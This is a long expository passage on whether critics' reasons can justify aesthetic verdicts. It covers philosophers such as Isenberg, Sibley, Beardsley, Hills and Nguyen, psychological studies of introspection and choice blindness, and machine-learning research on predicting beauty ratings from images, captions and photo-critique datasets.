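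On this account, someone who asks "Why should a wavy line make it good?" has misunderstood the reason. In the sunset comment, "the one dark boat gives the eye somewhere to rest" is an invitation for Anna to look across the bright sand and notice what happens when her eye reaches the boat, and it implies no rule about boats.

Isenberg went further and claimed that no purely descriptive statement in criticism would lead anyone to say in advance, "If that is true, I shall like the work better." Sibley (1959) calls this claim highly questionable in *Aesthetic Concepts*. The participant in Goree and colleagues' study who always picked the dogs would like a picture better on learning that it had a dog in it. Isenberg could answer that this shows what the participant likes but gives nobody a reason to call the picture good.

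A bigger difficulty is that his account may turn reasons into mere causes. If a stronger lamp or a cup of coffee helped Anna see what the critic sees, it would do what Isenberg thinks reasons do, but nobody would call it a reason. Some critical remarks also don't direct the eye to anything. If Anna learns that another photographer took exactly the same picture a year earlier, she may think less of this one, although it looks the same as before. It is also hard to check whether two people see the same quality. *Aesthetic Communication* (2025) considers the extreme view that aesthetic communication never succeeds, and points out that this would also be a reason to doubt that critics can justify their verdicts or pass them on.

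### Sibley on seeing that something is delicate

The British philosopher Frank Sibley focused on words such as "delicate", "graceful", "garish" and "balanced" rather than on verdicts. He called these words aesthetic terms because applying them takes taste or perceptiveness. Anyone with normal eyesight can tell that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved, but some people will not notice that it is delicate.

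A vase may be delicate because of its colour and curve, but Sibley argued that no list of such features could guarantee delicacy. He contrasted aesthetic terms with words like "intelligent", which also have no strict definition. Being good at chess isn't enough to make someone intelligent, but it can only count in favour, and after enough facts like this nobody could deny that the person is intelligent. By contrast, you could be told that a vase is pale, thin, curved and lightly mottled, along with any number of similar facts, and still reasonably wonder whether it is delicate. It might be insipid, since insipid things have much the same features. Nor does a feature always count in favour of delicacy, since a colour that makes one painting delicate can spoil another.

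A description can rule out some aesthetic terms. If a painting consists of a few pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background, it can't be garish. Sibley also allows, in a footnote, that a few descriptions might be enough to establish ugliness. His example is a face with only one eye, which is red and watery, a nose covered in warts, a twisted mouth and greenish skin.

Sibley then imagines a man with no taste who wants to hide it. The man studies which objects people call delicate, works out rules, and often says the right thing. Even when he is right, according to Sibley, "he has not seen, but guessed". A small change in an object could ruin his calculations. If someone falsely told him that a vase was delicate and invented an explanation, he wouldn't notice.

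People with taste can help others to see, and Sibley describes seven ways in which critics do it. The examples here apply them to the sunset photograph:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Point out plain features | "Look at the boat, and how dark it is" |
| Name the quality itself | "See how restful it is" |
| Link the two | "Doesn't that one dark shape make it restful?" |
| Use similes and metaphors | "The boat is like a full stop" |
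| Compare and contrast | "Imagine three boats there instead" |
| Repeat and vary | "Restful, still, settled" |
| Use tone, looks and gestures | A slow sweep of the hand that stops at the boat |

Parents do the same when they teach children these words. They start with things that already catch a child's attention, such as roses and spectacular sunsets, and tell the child that a tune is skipping or hurrying before they call it gay or solemn. Sibley thinks such teaching would fail if children didn't naturally tend to notice likenesses and respond with delight or distaste.

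None of this explains why talking can help someone see that a thing is graceful when it can't make them see that a book is brown. Sibley denies that there is anything left to explain. He says we get people to agree on a colour by taking the book into good light, and on grace by doing the things in the table. That is a little too quick, since we do know why good light helps. The philosopher Kendall Walton gave part of an explanation in 1970. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes sculpted reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*. People there would compare Picasso's flat canvas with their bulging reliefs and might find it cold or lifeless, where we find it violent. So what we perceive depends partly on which other works we compare a thing with, and a critic's words can change the comparison.

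Other philosophers disputed Sibley's starting point. Ted Cohen argued that there is no clear line between aesthetic and non-aesthetic terms, because most of Sibley's examples can sometimes be applied without special taste. Nearly anyone can tell that a skater is more graceful than someone falling downstairs. Peter Kivy argued that some aesthetic terms do have conditions for applying them, and that one can show that a piece of music is unified by pointing out how its themes recur. Sibley could accept many such cases as exceptions. He admits that some objects, such as glassware, are usually more delicate the thinner they are, but says that someone who merely followed this rule wouldn't be exercising taste.

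Philosophers who agree that criticism changes what people perceive disagree about what a critic's reasons support. *Must Reasons be Either Theoretical or Practical?* describes one proposal that they are reasons for action, and another that perceiving a quality can itself be the conclusion of reasoning. The article treats them as reasons to appreciate a work for its excellence. If the comment gives Anna only a reason to act, she has responded fully as soon as she looks at the boat, but if it gives her a reason for appreciation, she also has to value what she finds there.

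### Beardsley's general criteria

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that reasons had to be general. If the boat is a reason for calling this photograph good, something about it must count in favour of other pictures too, or it is hard to see why it counts here. Isenberg was right that there is no rule about wavy lines, but on Beardsley's view he should have looked for a more general one.

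Beardsley named three qualities that he thought always count in favour of a work: unity, complexity and intensity. More exactly, a work is better if it has more of one of them and no less of the other two. Let U, C and I stand for the three. Then picture A is better than picture B if

U(A) > U(B), C(A) ≥ C(B) and I(A) ≥ I(B),

or if A is ahead in complexity or intensity on the same terms. Other features count only when they raise one of the three. A touch of humour may heighten the tension in one tragedy and ruin another. In the same way, one dark boat may unify an empty beach and do nothing for a crowded harbour. The missing norm for the sunset is then "any picture that is more unified, and no less complex or intense, is better", which is far more plausible than a rule about boats.

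This rule doesn't settle which of two pictures is better when the qualities conflict, as they often do. A plain orange rectangle is more unified than the sunset photograph but much less complex, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The theory is also hard to test. If someone produces a picture that gets worse as it becomes more unified, Beardsley can reply that it must have lost some intensity, and nobody can measure intensity without relying on taste.

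Isenberg and Beardsley disagree about whether reasons depend on rules. *Rethinking Critical Communication* (2010) describes this as a dispute between particularists and generalists, and relates it to Jonathan Dancy's argument about reasons in ethics. Dancy points out that the pleasure an act would bring is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure only makes torture worse.

Sibley and Beardsley disagree less than they seem to. Sibley denied that any rule lets us infer delicacy from pale colours, but he said that whether delicacy makes a work good was a separate question. When he took up that question in 1983, he largely sided with Beardsley and held that qualities such as grace and elegance count in a work's favour unless they clash with something else in it. Hoffmann explains in *Normativity and Thick Aesthetic Concepts* that, on the standard theory, words like "delicate" both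 describe and evaluate, so someone who calls a vase delicate is normally already giving it some praise. A learner could therefore accept Beardsley's rule and still need taste to tell whether the boat unifies the picture.

### Can Ben take someone's word for it?

Suppose a friend whose taste Ben trusts tells him that the photograph is beautiful. Ben might take the friend's word, which is called aesthetic testimony, as a reason to believe it. In 1980 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim stated what he called the acquaintance principle. Under this principle, judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can hardly ever pass from one person to another. If this is right, Ben can't properly judge the photograph beautiful until he sees it.

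As a strict rule, the principle is too strong. Most people who call the Taj Mahal beautiful have seen only photographs of it, and that seems acceptable. So experience of a good enough substitute must sometimes count. Historians also conclude that certain lost Greek paintings were beautiful, because ancient writers with good judgement praised them and other works by the same artists' rivals survive in copies. But there is clearly something behind the principle, as these sentences show:

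| What Ben might say | How it sounds |
|---|---|
| "The photograph is a metre wide, though I've never seen it" | Normal |
| "The photograph is beautiful, though I've never seen it" | Odd |
| "The photograph must be beautiful" | Normal |
| "Apparently the photograph is beautiful" | Normal |

Pessimists about aesthetic testimony think the second sentence sounds odd because there is something wrong with Ben's believing it on someone's word. Robert Hopkins distinguishes two kinds of pessimist. One says testimony can't give Ben knowledge of beauty. The other says it can, but a further norm forbids him to rely on it, much as a juror may know something about a defendant from the newspapers and still not be allowed to use it. Hopkins thinks the second kind of pessimism is easier to defend, because nobody has found a good explanation of why testimony should fail to pass on knowledge in this one area.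 Pessimists can also appeal to Kant's hundred voices. If everyone I trust disagrees with me about a photograph's beauty, I may become less sure, but I don't usually switch to their verdict as I would adopt their figure for its width.

Optimists reply that people rely on aesthetic testimony constantly, for instance when they travel to see a cathedral because friends said it was beautiful. A pessimist can answer that such travellers need only believe they will probably enjoy it. But this answer doesn't cover someone who votes to protect a remote valley she will never visit, since she is relying on the valley's beauty and not on her own future enjoyment.

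Aaron Meskin, an optimist, thinks that testimony about art often fails because many people who give it know little about art or are repeating what they think they ought to say, and they are hard to tell from good judges. If so, Ben has as much reason to be careful with opinions about photographs as with tips about shares, but a reliable judge could still give him knowledge. This fits the fact that we more readily take someone's word that a beach is beautiful than that a painting is. Meskin's account doesn't explain why the odd sentence sounds odd, because the sentence sounds just as odd when Ben's friend is known to be an excellent judge.

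Jon Robson, another optimist, separates believing from asserting. It may be improper for Ben to assert that the photograph is beautiful but proper for him to believe it. Some linguistic evidence supports this distinction. "The soup is delicious, though I haven't tried it" also sounds odd, yet few people doubt that a trusted friend can let you know that a soup is delicious. "The photograph isn't beautiful" suggests that the speaker has seen it, just as "The photograph is beautiful" does. Both sentences seem to imply that the speaker has had the experience, whether or not they know what they are talking about. However, speakers can withdraw most things that a sentence merely suggests, and this suggestion is hard to withdraw, since adding "though I've never seen it" is an attempt to do so and sounds odd.

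Some philosophers go further and think that calling a thing beautiful expresses a response to it, as "Wow!" does, more than it states a fact. This view easily explains the oddness, since Ben has had no response to express. But it makes it harder to explain why "Apparently the photograph is beautiful" sounds like a report that something is probably true, while "Apparently wow" makes no sense.

### Nguyen on engagement

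C. Thi Nguyen explains people's resistance to testimony by what they want from art. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, he points out that if they mainly wanted correct beliefs about which pictures are good, it would be sensible to find the best critics and believe them. But people think that someone who did this would be missing the point. Nguyen concludes that the point is to engage with the work by looking, comparing, forming an opinion, and looking again.

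He compares this with games. A keen chess player tries hard to win, but usually plays for the sake of the struggle. She could win more often by getting moves from a computer, but she would lose that struggle. A viewer likewise tries to judge a picture correctly, and without that aim would have no reason to look so carefully, but the value lies mostly in the effort. A rule against borrowing other people's verdicts protects that effort, like the rule against looking up the answers to a crossword.

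On this account, reasons are less of a threat than bare verdicts. The remark about the boat gives Anna something to try, which "It's a 7.8" does not. But a critic can explain so much that Anna never gets to discover anything herself.

Nguyen's theory explains the exceptions well. He had noted in an earlier paper that people readily accept testimony for some purposes and not others. If a museum is on fire and Ben has time to save one picture, nobody would want him to form his own opinion first. The theory explains less well why Ben's sentence sounds odd. A friend who tells you the answer to a crossword clue may spoil the puzzle, but you then know the answer and can state it without sounding odd. Nguyen gives Ben a reason not to ask his friend, but it is less clear what stops Ben from saying that the photograph is beautiful once he has asked.

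### Hills on understanding why

Alison Hills thinks that what testimony fails to provide is understanding. According to her, someone who understands why a thing is so can do more than state the explanation. Let p be "the photograph is beautiful" and q be "the wet sand repeats the orange of the sky, and the one dark boat gives the eye somewhere to rest". A person who understands why p is true can usually

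- follow someone else's explanation that p because q, and give it in their own words;
- work out p from q, and pick out q when told only that p is true;
- do the same for a new case, with a similar verdict p′ and similar reasons q′.

The abilities in the last line distinguish understanding an explanation from believing a correct one. A critic who is right may tell Ben that p because q, and Ben may believe it. If testimony can give knowledge, he then knows why the photograph is beautiful. But if he sees another picture, with a pale boat near the edge of the frame, and has no idea whether the same reasons apply, he doesn't understand them. Similarly, a student can memorise why a proof works and still be unable to do the next exercise.

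This lets Hills explain why pessimism is attractive without denying that Ben can learn from his friend. Someone can come to know a fact just by being told it, but being told how to swim isn't enough to make them able to do it. If people value aesthetic understanding, and not just true beliefs about beauty, they have reason to work things out for themselves.

If Sibley is right that no rules lead from plain features to aesthetic qualities, it isn't obvious how anyone could apply q′ to a new picture. Part of the answer is that q mentions more than plain features. "Gives the eye somewhere to rest" describes the boat's effect on a viewer, and one has to look at a new picture to tell whether its boat has the same effect. Hills's abilities would then depend on perception as well as reasoning. Sibley's man without taste might follow an explanation and repeat it in his own words, but if someone moved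 the boat, he probably couldn't tell whether it still had that effect.

Another objection is that Hills requires too much verbal explanation. Some photographers reliably choose the best of fifty nearly identical frames but can't say anything useful about why. Hills can reply that they have excellent taste but lack understanding, which seems fair if they can't explain their choices. Sibley's table suggests that some of them could explain with few words, by covering the boat with a thumb and then uncovering it. Hills's tests also require the right reasons, and a fluent critic may be wrong about what moved her. Whether she is wrong is a question for psychology.

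### With and without the experience

Ben has the critic's reasons and no experience of the photograph. Anna has the same reasons and is looking at it. Each view has different consequences for them:

| View | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Can accept the joint verdict of good critics, but has no feeling of his own to set beside it | May come to enjoy what the critic points out |
| Kant | Can report what pleases others, but can't make a judgement of taste | Can judge, if she goes by her own pleasure and not by the reasons |
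| Isenberg | Doesn't yet fully understand the reasons | Can complete their meaning by looking |
| Sibley | Can rule out a few descriptions and guess at others | May see that the picture is restful, if one of the seven methods works on her |
| Beardsley | Can infer that the boat makes the picture better, if he trusts the critic that it adds unity and costs nothing else | Can check whether it does |
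| Pessimists about testimony | Either can't know that the picture is beautiful or shouldn't rely on knowing it | Can form a proper judgement |
| Optimists about testimony | Can know that it is beautiful, if the critic is reliable | Has further evidence, and the enjoyment |
| Nguyen | Can use the verdict for practical purposes, but has missed the activity that matters | Benefits from the reasons as long as they keep her looking |
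| Hills | May know why the picture is beautiful without understanding why | Understands if she can also explain it and judge similar pictures |

Anna may follow every suggestion, see exactly how the boat interrupts the orange, and still find the picture dull. Hume would ask whether she lacks practice or has a different temperament. If it is temperament, neither she nor the critic is at fault. Kant would tell her to keep her verdict for now but expect that it might change as she looks at more pictures. Isenberg would say the critic has already done everything reasons can do.

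## Do people's explanations of beauty match what moved them?

When someone comments that the sunset is beautiful because the dark boat gives the eye somewhere to rest, she is usually also claiming to know why she likes it. She could be wrong about that even if she describes the boat accurately. Perhaps the warm light moved her, and she mentioned the boat because it was easier to write about. A model trained to treat her comment as the correct explanation would then learn to associate beauty with boats.

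Psychologists check such explanations by changing one thing about what people are judging and comparing the judgements of people given different versions. They then ask these people what influenced them.

### Stockings, novels and accents

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

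In another of their experiments, which is closer to art criticism, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read the original. Others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. Including either description changed the average rating of the extract's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the description of the crib said it had increased the impact.

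Students who had read a shortened version then read the missing descriptions and guessed what effect these would have had. Their guesses closely matched what the other students reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on a shared theory of what makes writing moving, and that people explaining their own reactions often do this without realising it. Such theories can be right, and the researchers expect people to explain themselves accurately when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, as a crooked horizon might be.

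If this is how people explain beauty, a text-only model could learn the same theory from their writing and apply it to pictures it has never been shown. Training on explanations would then teach a model what people believe makes pictures beautiful, which may differ from what moves them.

People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. In a third experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was either friendly or cold, depending on the version. Most of those who saw the friendly version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that disliking these features had made them like him less, but the experiment suggests that they disliked the features because they disliked him. A critic who loves a photograph may likewise admire its colours because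 she loves it, and then give the colours as her reason.

#### How much do these experiments show?

Nisbett and Wilson admit they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than people's reports. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In a version with four different nightgowns, someone who gave the fabric as her reason may have been right that it mattered more than position.

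The Updike result has a further weakness. A scene in which a baby drowns may already be so upsetting that a few lines about a crib can't raise its rating much, even if they do affect readers.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. It also objects to using agreement between participants and outside guessers as evidence. That objection is fair when agreement is the only evidence, since people who could observe their own minds might also agree with good guessers. In the Updike experiment, however, both groups agreed on an effect that the ratings didn't show.

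People's accuracy also varied. Another 90 students watched and rated a documentary, some with a power saw running outside and some with the projector out of focus. Neither problem detectably affected their ratings, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who saw the blurred film said the same about the focus.

According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* describes how Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in 1984 as a rich source of data that researchers can combine with other data. These positions are compatible with the view that a sincere explanation is evidence about what moved someone but needs checking.

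### Defending a choice nobody made

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observe that psychologists often cited the 1977 paper but no experimental programme had continued its work. They had devised a new method to fill this gap. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they secretly gave people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. The researchers called this choice blindness.

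Suppose someone picks a photograph of a woman without earrings, receives a photograph of a different woman who is wearing them, and says, "I liked her earrings." The earrings can't be the reason for the original choice. Yet the British Psychological Society reports that explanations of swapped and real choices did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. A developer collecting comments about photographs therefore couldn't rely on detail and confidence to filter out the mistaken ones.

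Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Participants might also have hardly cared which of two similar faces they chose, but tests with other materials make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), people tasted jams and smelled teas, and noticed no more than half of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applies the method to investments and pensions, and describes earlier research in which many people missed the swaps even after experimenters accounted for participants' attention and engagement in the task.

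These results may be less damaging for a learner than they seem. The person who praises the earrings is wrong about her choice, but she may correctly describe something attractive in the photograph she is holding. If a dataset pairs her comment with that photograph, a model could still learn that people like earrings. It would go wrong if it used the comment to predict which of the two faces she prefers.

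### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Having to explain a verdict can also change it. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already rated, ranging from the experts' favourite to one they placed near the bottom. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Then everyone rated the jams.

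*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, in The MIT Press Reader, reports that the correlation between students' and experts' ratings of jams was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed the jams, but only 0.11 for those who had. In a second experiment, with 243 students, those who analysed their reasons for preferring certain university courses also moved away from expert opinion, defined as the ratings of students who had taken the courses.

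People who prefer a cheap jam to the one experts recommend may still be happy with it, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used the participants' own later opinions as the standard. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, two of them photographs of cats. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All the women rated the posters from 1 to 9, and then each chose one to take home as a gift.

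| Group | Average rating of art posters | Average rating of humorous posters | Took an art poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote about their studies | 7.1 | 3.9 | 20 of 21 |
| Gave reasons | 6.0 | 5.5 | 14 of 22 |

About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter reached 40 of them by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging 0.26 standard deviations below the overall mean, while the other group averaged 0.26 above it.

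Wilson and colleagues think that people give reasons that are easy to put into words. Someone charmed by a Monet may find, when she has to explain herself, that she can only say the colours are a bit dull and a haystack isn't very interesting, and then talk herself into liking it less. In the experiment, women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, though the women in the other group didn't like those posters much. On average, the attitude expressed in a woman's reasons correlated at 0.93 with her ratings.

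If people providing training data write an explanation before they give a score, the two may match closely because writing the explanation changed the score. A high correlation between explanations and scores therefore doesn't show that the explanations are accurate. Asking for the score first would at least keep the explanation from influencing it.

The evidence about regret is weaker than the evidence about choice. If women regretted their posters because giving reasons led them to choose the wrong one, those who gave reasons and still took an art poster should have been as happy as the group that didn't give reasons. They were somewhat less happy, averaging −0.10 compared with 0.23. Only six women who gave reasons and took a humorous poster answered the telephone questions, too few to show whether they were especially disappointed.

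#### Objections and replications

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, in The MIT Press Reader, doubt the jam experiment shows that thinking does any harm. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have relied on muddled memories. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. Newell and Shanks admit that five people are too few to prove anything. Their objection also doesn't explain the poster experiment, because the women could still see the posters as they wrote.

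Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel present the jam experiment as a teaching demonstration. They report average correlations near 0.6 when participants gave no reasons and below 0.2 when they did. Their work is more a guide to the procedure than an independent test, so it adds little to the original evidence.

A related claim has failed such tests. Some psychologists had reported that people made better complex decisions, such as choosing a car, if they solved anagrams for a few minutes instead of thinking about the choice. Newell and Shanks describe a later experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of their book, reports their wider argument that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions doesn't replicate. The car experiments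 didn't ask people to write down reasons, so their failure to replicate doesn't refute the poster result, but it is a good reason not to treat a finding from 43 students as settled.

### Do trained people explain themselves better?

A developer who wants more reliable explanations might ask people who have studied art. Wilson and colleagues compared students who had taken more art courses with those who had taken fewer, using the same satisfaction scores:

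| Art courses | Wrote about their studies | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 0.21 | −0.54 |
| More | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Giving reasons seems to have harmed mainly students with little art training. However, the researchers had information about art courses for only 35 students, and the effect of giving reasons did not differ significantly between those with more training and those with less (p = 0.14).

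They suggest that people who know a subject have more consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons come to mind will probably support their first reaction. Students who had taken more art courses did give somewhat more consistent reasons about the art posters, though not about the humorous ones. But consistent reasons can still be wrong: a trained critic who likes a painting for its composition but credits its colours will keep her favourable verdict and explain it falsely. The poster experiment suggests that training may protect people's verdicts, but it doesn't show that training helps them identify what moved them.

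Training might also help by giving people better words. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler had people taste a red wine, then either describe it or do an unrelated verbal task, and then try to pick it out from several wines. They compared people who didn't drink wine, untrained wine drinkers, and trained experts. They hypothesized that describing a wine harms recognition when someone can taste more than they can say. Untrained drinkers would then be the most susceptible, because they notice differences between wines but lack the experts' vocabulary for them. Many members of a photography website may likewise notice more in a photo than they can describe.

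### Familiarity

People, trained or not, are unlikely to mention some influences on their taste, such as having seen a picture before. The psychologist James Cutting reported in 2003 that students tended to prefer Impressionist paintings that appeared more often in books. Publishers may simply choose better paintings, but the preference disappeared when Cutting repeatedly showed students the less familiar paintings during a course, without discussing them.

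Repeated viewing may do more than make a picture familiar, by giving people a chance to notice how good or bad it is. In 2013, Aaron Meskin and colleagues tested whether seeing bad paintings repeatedly also makes people like them more. They used pictures by Thomas Kinkade, a popular painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. Students came to like the Kinkades less after seeing them more often, but this didn't happen with the Millais paintings.

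These experiments make it harder to dismiss either explanation of why people like famous works. They also show why a learner needs more than people's comments. Someone who came to love a painting by seeing it on posters may say she loves it for its brushwork, and she could be partly right if repeated viewing helped her notice the brushwork.

### Does beauty escape description?

Someone who knew her own reactions perfectly might still be unable to put them into words. Conwell and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the information behind people's beauty ratings a verbal description preserves. They used 900 pictures with a wide range of subjects and moods, each rated by 100 to 110 people.

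To test a network, they recorded its internal numbers for every picture, one layer at a time. They fitted a weighted sum of these numbers, like the formula for liking paintings, to the ratings of 899 pictures and used it to predict the average rating of the remaining one. They repeated this for every picture. A weighted sum does little processing of its own, so accurate predictions mean that the network's numbers already contain most of the information needed to predict the ratings.

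If r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, the score is

r² / 0.988²,

where 0.988 measures how reliable the average ratings are. A correlation of 0.85 gives 0.7225 / 0.976, or about 74% of the explainable variance. That is roughly what the best image-only network achieved. It had learned from about a billion images, and the average for all 18 image-only networks, including this one, was 61%. OpenAI's CLIP models, which had learned to match images to text, scored between 80.5% and 87%.

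#### What did language add?

CLIP's lead over the image-only networks could come from its different training pictures, so Conwell and colleagues also compared networks with the same designs, trained on the same 15 million pictures. Some learned only to recognise altered copies of the same picture, some only to match pictures to their texts, and some to do both.

| Training task | Gain over images alone, in percentage points |
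|---|---|
| Matching pictures to text | 1.0 (not statistically significant) |
| Both tasks | 6.7 |

The researchers conclude that adding language to visual training can improve what a network learns about beauty. The result fits that conclusion, but some of the gain may have come from training on a second task, whether or not it involved language. Comparing these networks with ones trained on two visual tasks would show how much of the gain came from language.

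#### From pictures to captions

They then captioned each picture with a program called CLIPCap, which converts CLIP's embedding of the picture into a form that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can use to write a caption. When GPT-2 still had the converted embedding, its internal numbers predicted beauty about as well as CLIP's own. When it received only the finished caption, the score fell to 38.6%. Counting which words were in the captions gave 19.4%, so the way the words were combined also helped predict beauty.

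The researchers tried two other caption writers and two other language models to process the captions. The table gives the percentage of explainable variance for each combination:

| Language model | CLIPCap captions | CLIPReward captions | GIT captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 38.6 | 46.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38.5 | 45.2 | 47.8 |
| SBERT | 51.6 | 54.8 | 59.9 |

Conwell and colleagues write that no combination exceeds 58%, although their table gives 59.9% for the best one. They also give two scores for the image encoder they used for comparison, 84.8% in the text and 82.7% in the table. They describe the paper as a work in progress. Neither discrepancy changes the main result, that the captions predicted beauty much less accurately than the images did.

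The researchers suggest that the difference between an image's score and its description's score could measure how ineffable beauty is, meaning how much of it can't be put into words. In their table, the gap is 44 points with GPT-2 and CLIPCap but 23 points with SBERT and GIT. The pictures and people's ratings were the same, so changing the models removed nearly half of the supposed ineffability. Better descriptions might or might not close the remaining gap.

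The captions also weren't meant to explain beauty. A caption such as "a boat on a beach at sunset" fits thousands of photographs, good and bad, and leaves out where the boat is in the picture and what it adds. The researchers acknowledge that some descriptions convey beauty better than others, and that mentioning an important detail may be essential. As a next step, they propose combining several people's descriptions of each picture.

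Human comments would make a fairer test, but they can include the verdict. Given "It is beautiful because of the dark boat", a language model could predict a high rating from the word "beautiful" and ignore the boat, so the researchers would have to remove such praise first. They would also need many photographs of the same subject. Across 900 varied pictures, captions may predict ratings fairly well just by distinguishing a lake from a rubbish dump, which would not help anyone choose between two sunsets.

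## What do models learn from written critiques, and do they use the picture?

Photographers have posted hundreds of thousands of comments on each other's pictures, so researchers can train a model on explanations of beauty by collecting these comments instead of paying people to write new ones. The collections differ in who wrote the critiques, and one of the newest consists of critiques written by other models.

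Chang, Lu and Chen (2017) believed that their *Aesthetic Critiques Generation for Photos* was the first study to generate comments on a photograph's aesthetics instead of a score. Their Photo Critique Captioning Dataset (PCCD) has 4,235 photographs and 29,645 comments from professional photographers, who discussed and scored seven aspects of each picture.

Koustav Ghosal, Aakanksha Rana and Aljosa Smolic built a much larger collection for *Aesthetic Image Captioning From Weakly-Labelled Photographs* (2019) from the comments that members had left under AVA's contest photographs. Members wrote freely and made typos, so the researchers cleaned the comments before releasing them as AVA-Captions. Cleaning can remove garbled or empty comments, but it can't identify comments whose writers were mistaken about what moved them.

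Daniel Vera Nieto, Luigi Celona and Clara Fernandez Labrador collected 73,965 photographs and 219,790 comments from Reddit forums for *Understanding Aesthetics with Language* (2022). The forums serve both amateurs and professionals, and their rules require every direct reply to a photograph to be a critique, so the comments were partly filtered before they were collected. Comments average 49 words, and the longest has 1,286. The resulting Reddit Photo Critique Dataset has about 17 times as many photographs as PCCD and seven times as many comments.

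*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used several models to write the critiques. The researchers collected photographs, paintings and virtual images such as game scenes, and kept 54,300 after removing duplicates and poor or uninformative pictures. The models answered requests to describe, evaluate or improve each picture, and Claude Opus 5 checked whether the answers followed the request and matched the picture. This left 519,136 pairs of requests and answers, and auditors accepted 95.3% of a sample of 1,000. A model trained on these pairs may learn to describe pictures accurately, but it gets no new evidence about what people find moving.

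### Do reasons make the scores more accurate?

One sentence was enough to choose between the 64 rules in the earlier example, so reasons might also help a model predict beauty scores. Three recent methods use reasons in different ways. The fairest comparison for each is a model trained on the same pictures and scores without the reasons.

#### Scoring through named concepts

In *From Concepts to Judgments*, Liu and Wagemans (2026) built a model that scores photographs using only qualities people have names for. They started with CLIP's embeddings of photographs, each a list of 1,024 numbers. To teach the model "rule of thirds", a guideline for placing the subject off-centre, they took the 100 photographs people had rated highest for it and the 100 rated lowest. A simple program then found the direction in the embedding space that best separated the two groups.

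The model measures how far a new picture lies along each direction. If x is the picture's embedding and c the direction for a concept, the picture's value for that concept is

(x · c) / |c|²,

where x · c means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. With only two numbers per embedding, a sunset at (0.8, 0.6) and a "colour harmony" direction of (1, 1) give 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. The predicted score is a weighted sum of these values, as in Iigaya and colleagues' formula for liking paintings. If colour harmony has a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.07 to the sunset's score.

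The reasons came from people, but as ratings rather than written critiques. People rated the AADB photographs on eleven attributes chosen in consultation with professional photographers. In the fitted model, interesting content had the most weight and repetition had almost none.

Named concepts alone predicted scores less accurately than a plain weighted sum of all 1,024 numbers. Liu and Wagemans therefore added a correction, a second weighted sum that uses the whole embedding to predict what the concepts miss. The table gives the rank correlation with people's average scores:

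| Collection | Plain CLIP, no concepts | Concepts only | Concepts plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AADB (photographs) | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| PARA (photographs) | 0.872 | 0.803 | 0.877 |
| BAID (artworks) | 0.435 | 0.380 | 0.502 |

The last column looks like evidence that concepts help, but a little algebra weakens it. The concept score is itself a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so adding the correction gives

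(a · x + b) + (r · x + d) = (a + r) · x + (b + d),

which is just another weighted sum of the same 1,024 numbers. The combined model can't compute anything that plain CLIP with a weighted sum can't. Concepts can only influence which weights the fitting arrives at. That explains the near tie on photographs, and it means that the gain on artworks must come from some difference in how the researchers fitted the two models.

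For artworks, the concepts were 26 styles and seven genres. On BAID, Abstract Expressionism raised the predicted score most and Fauvism lowered it most. These labels may predict votes, but a painting's style label alone would be a strange reason for disliking it.

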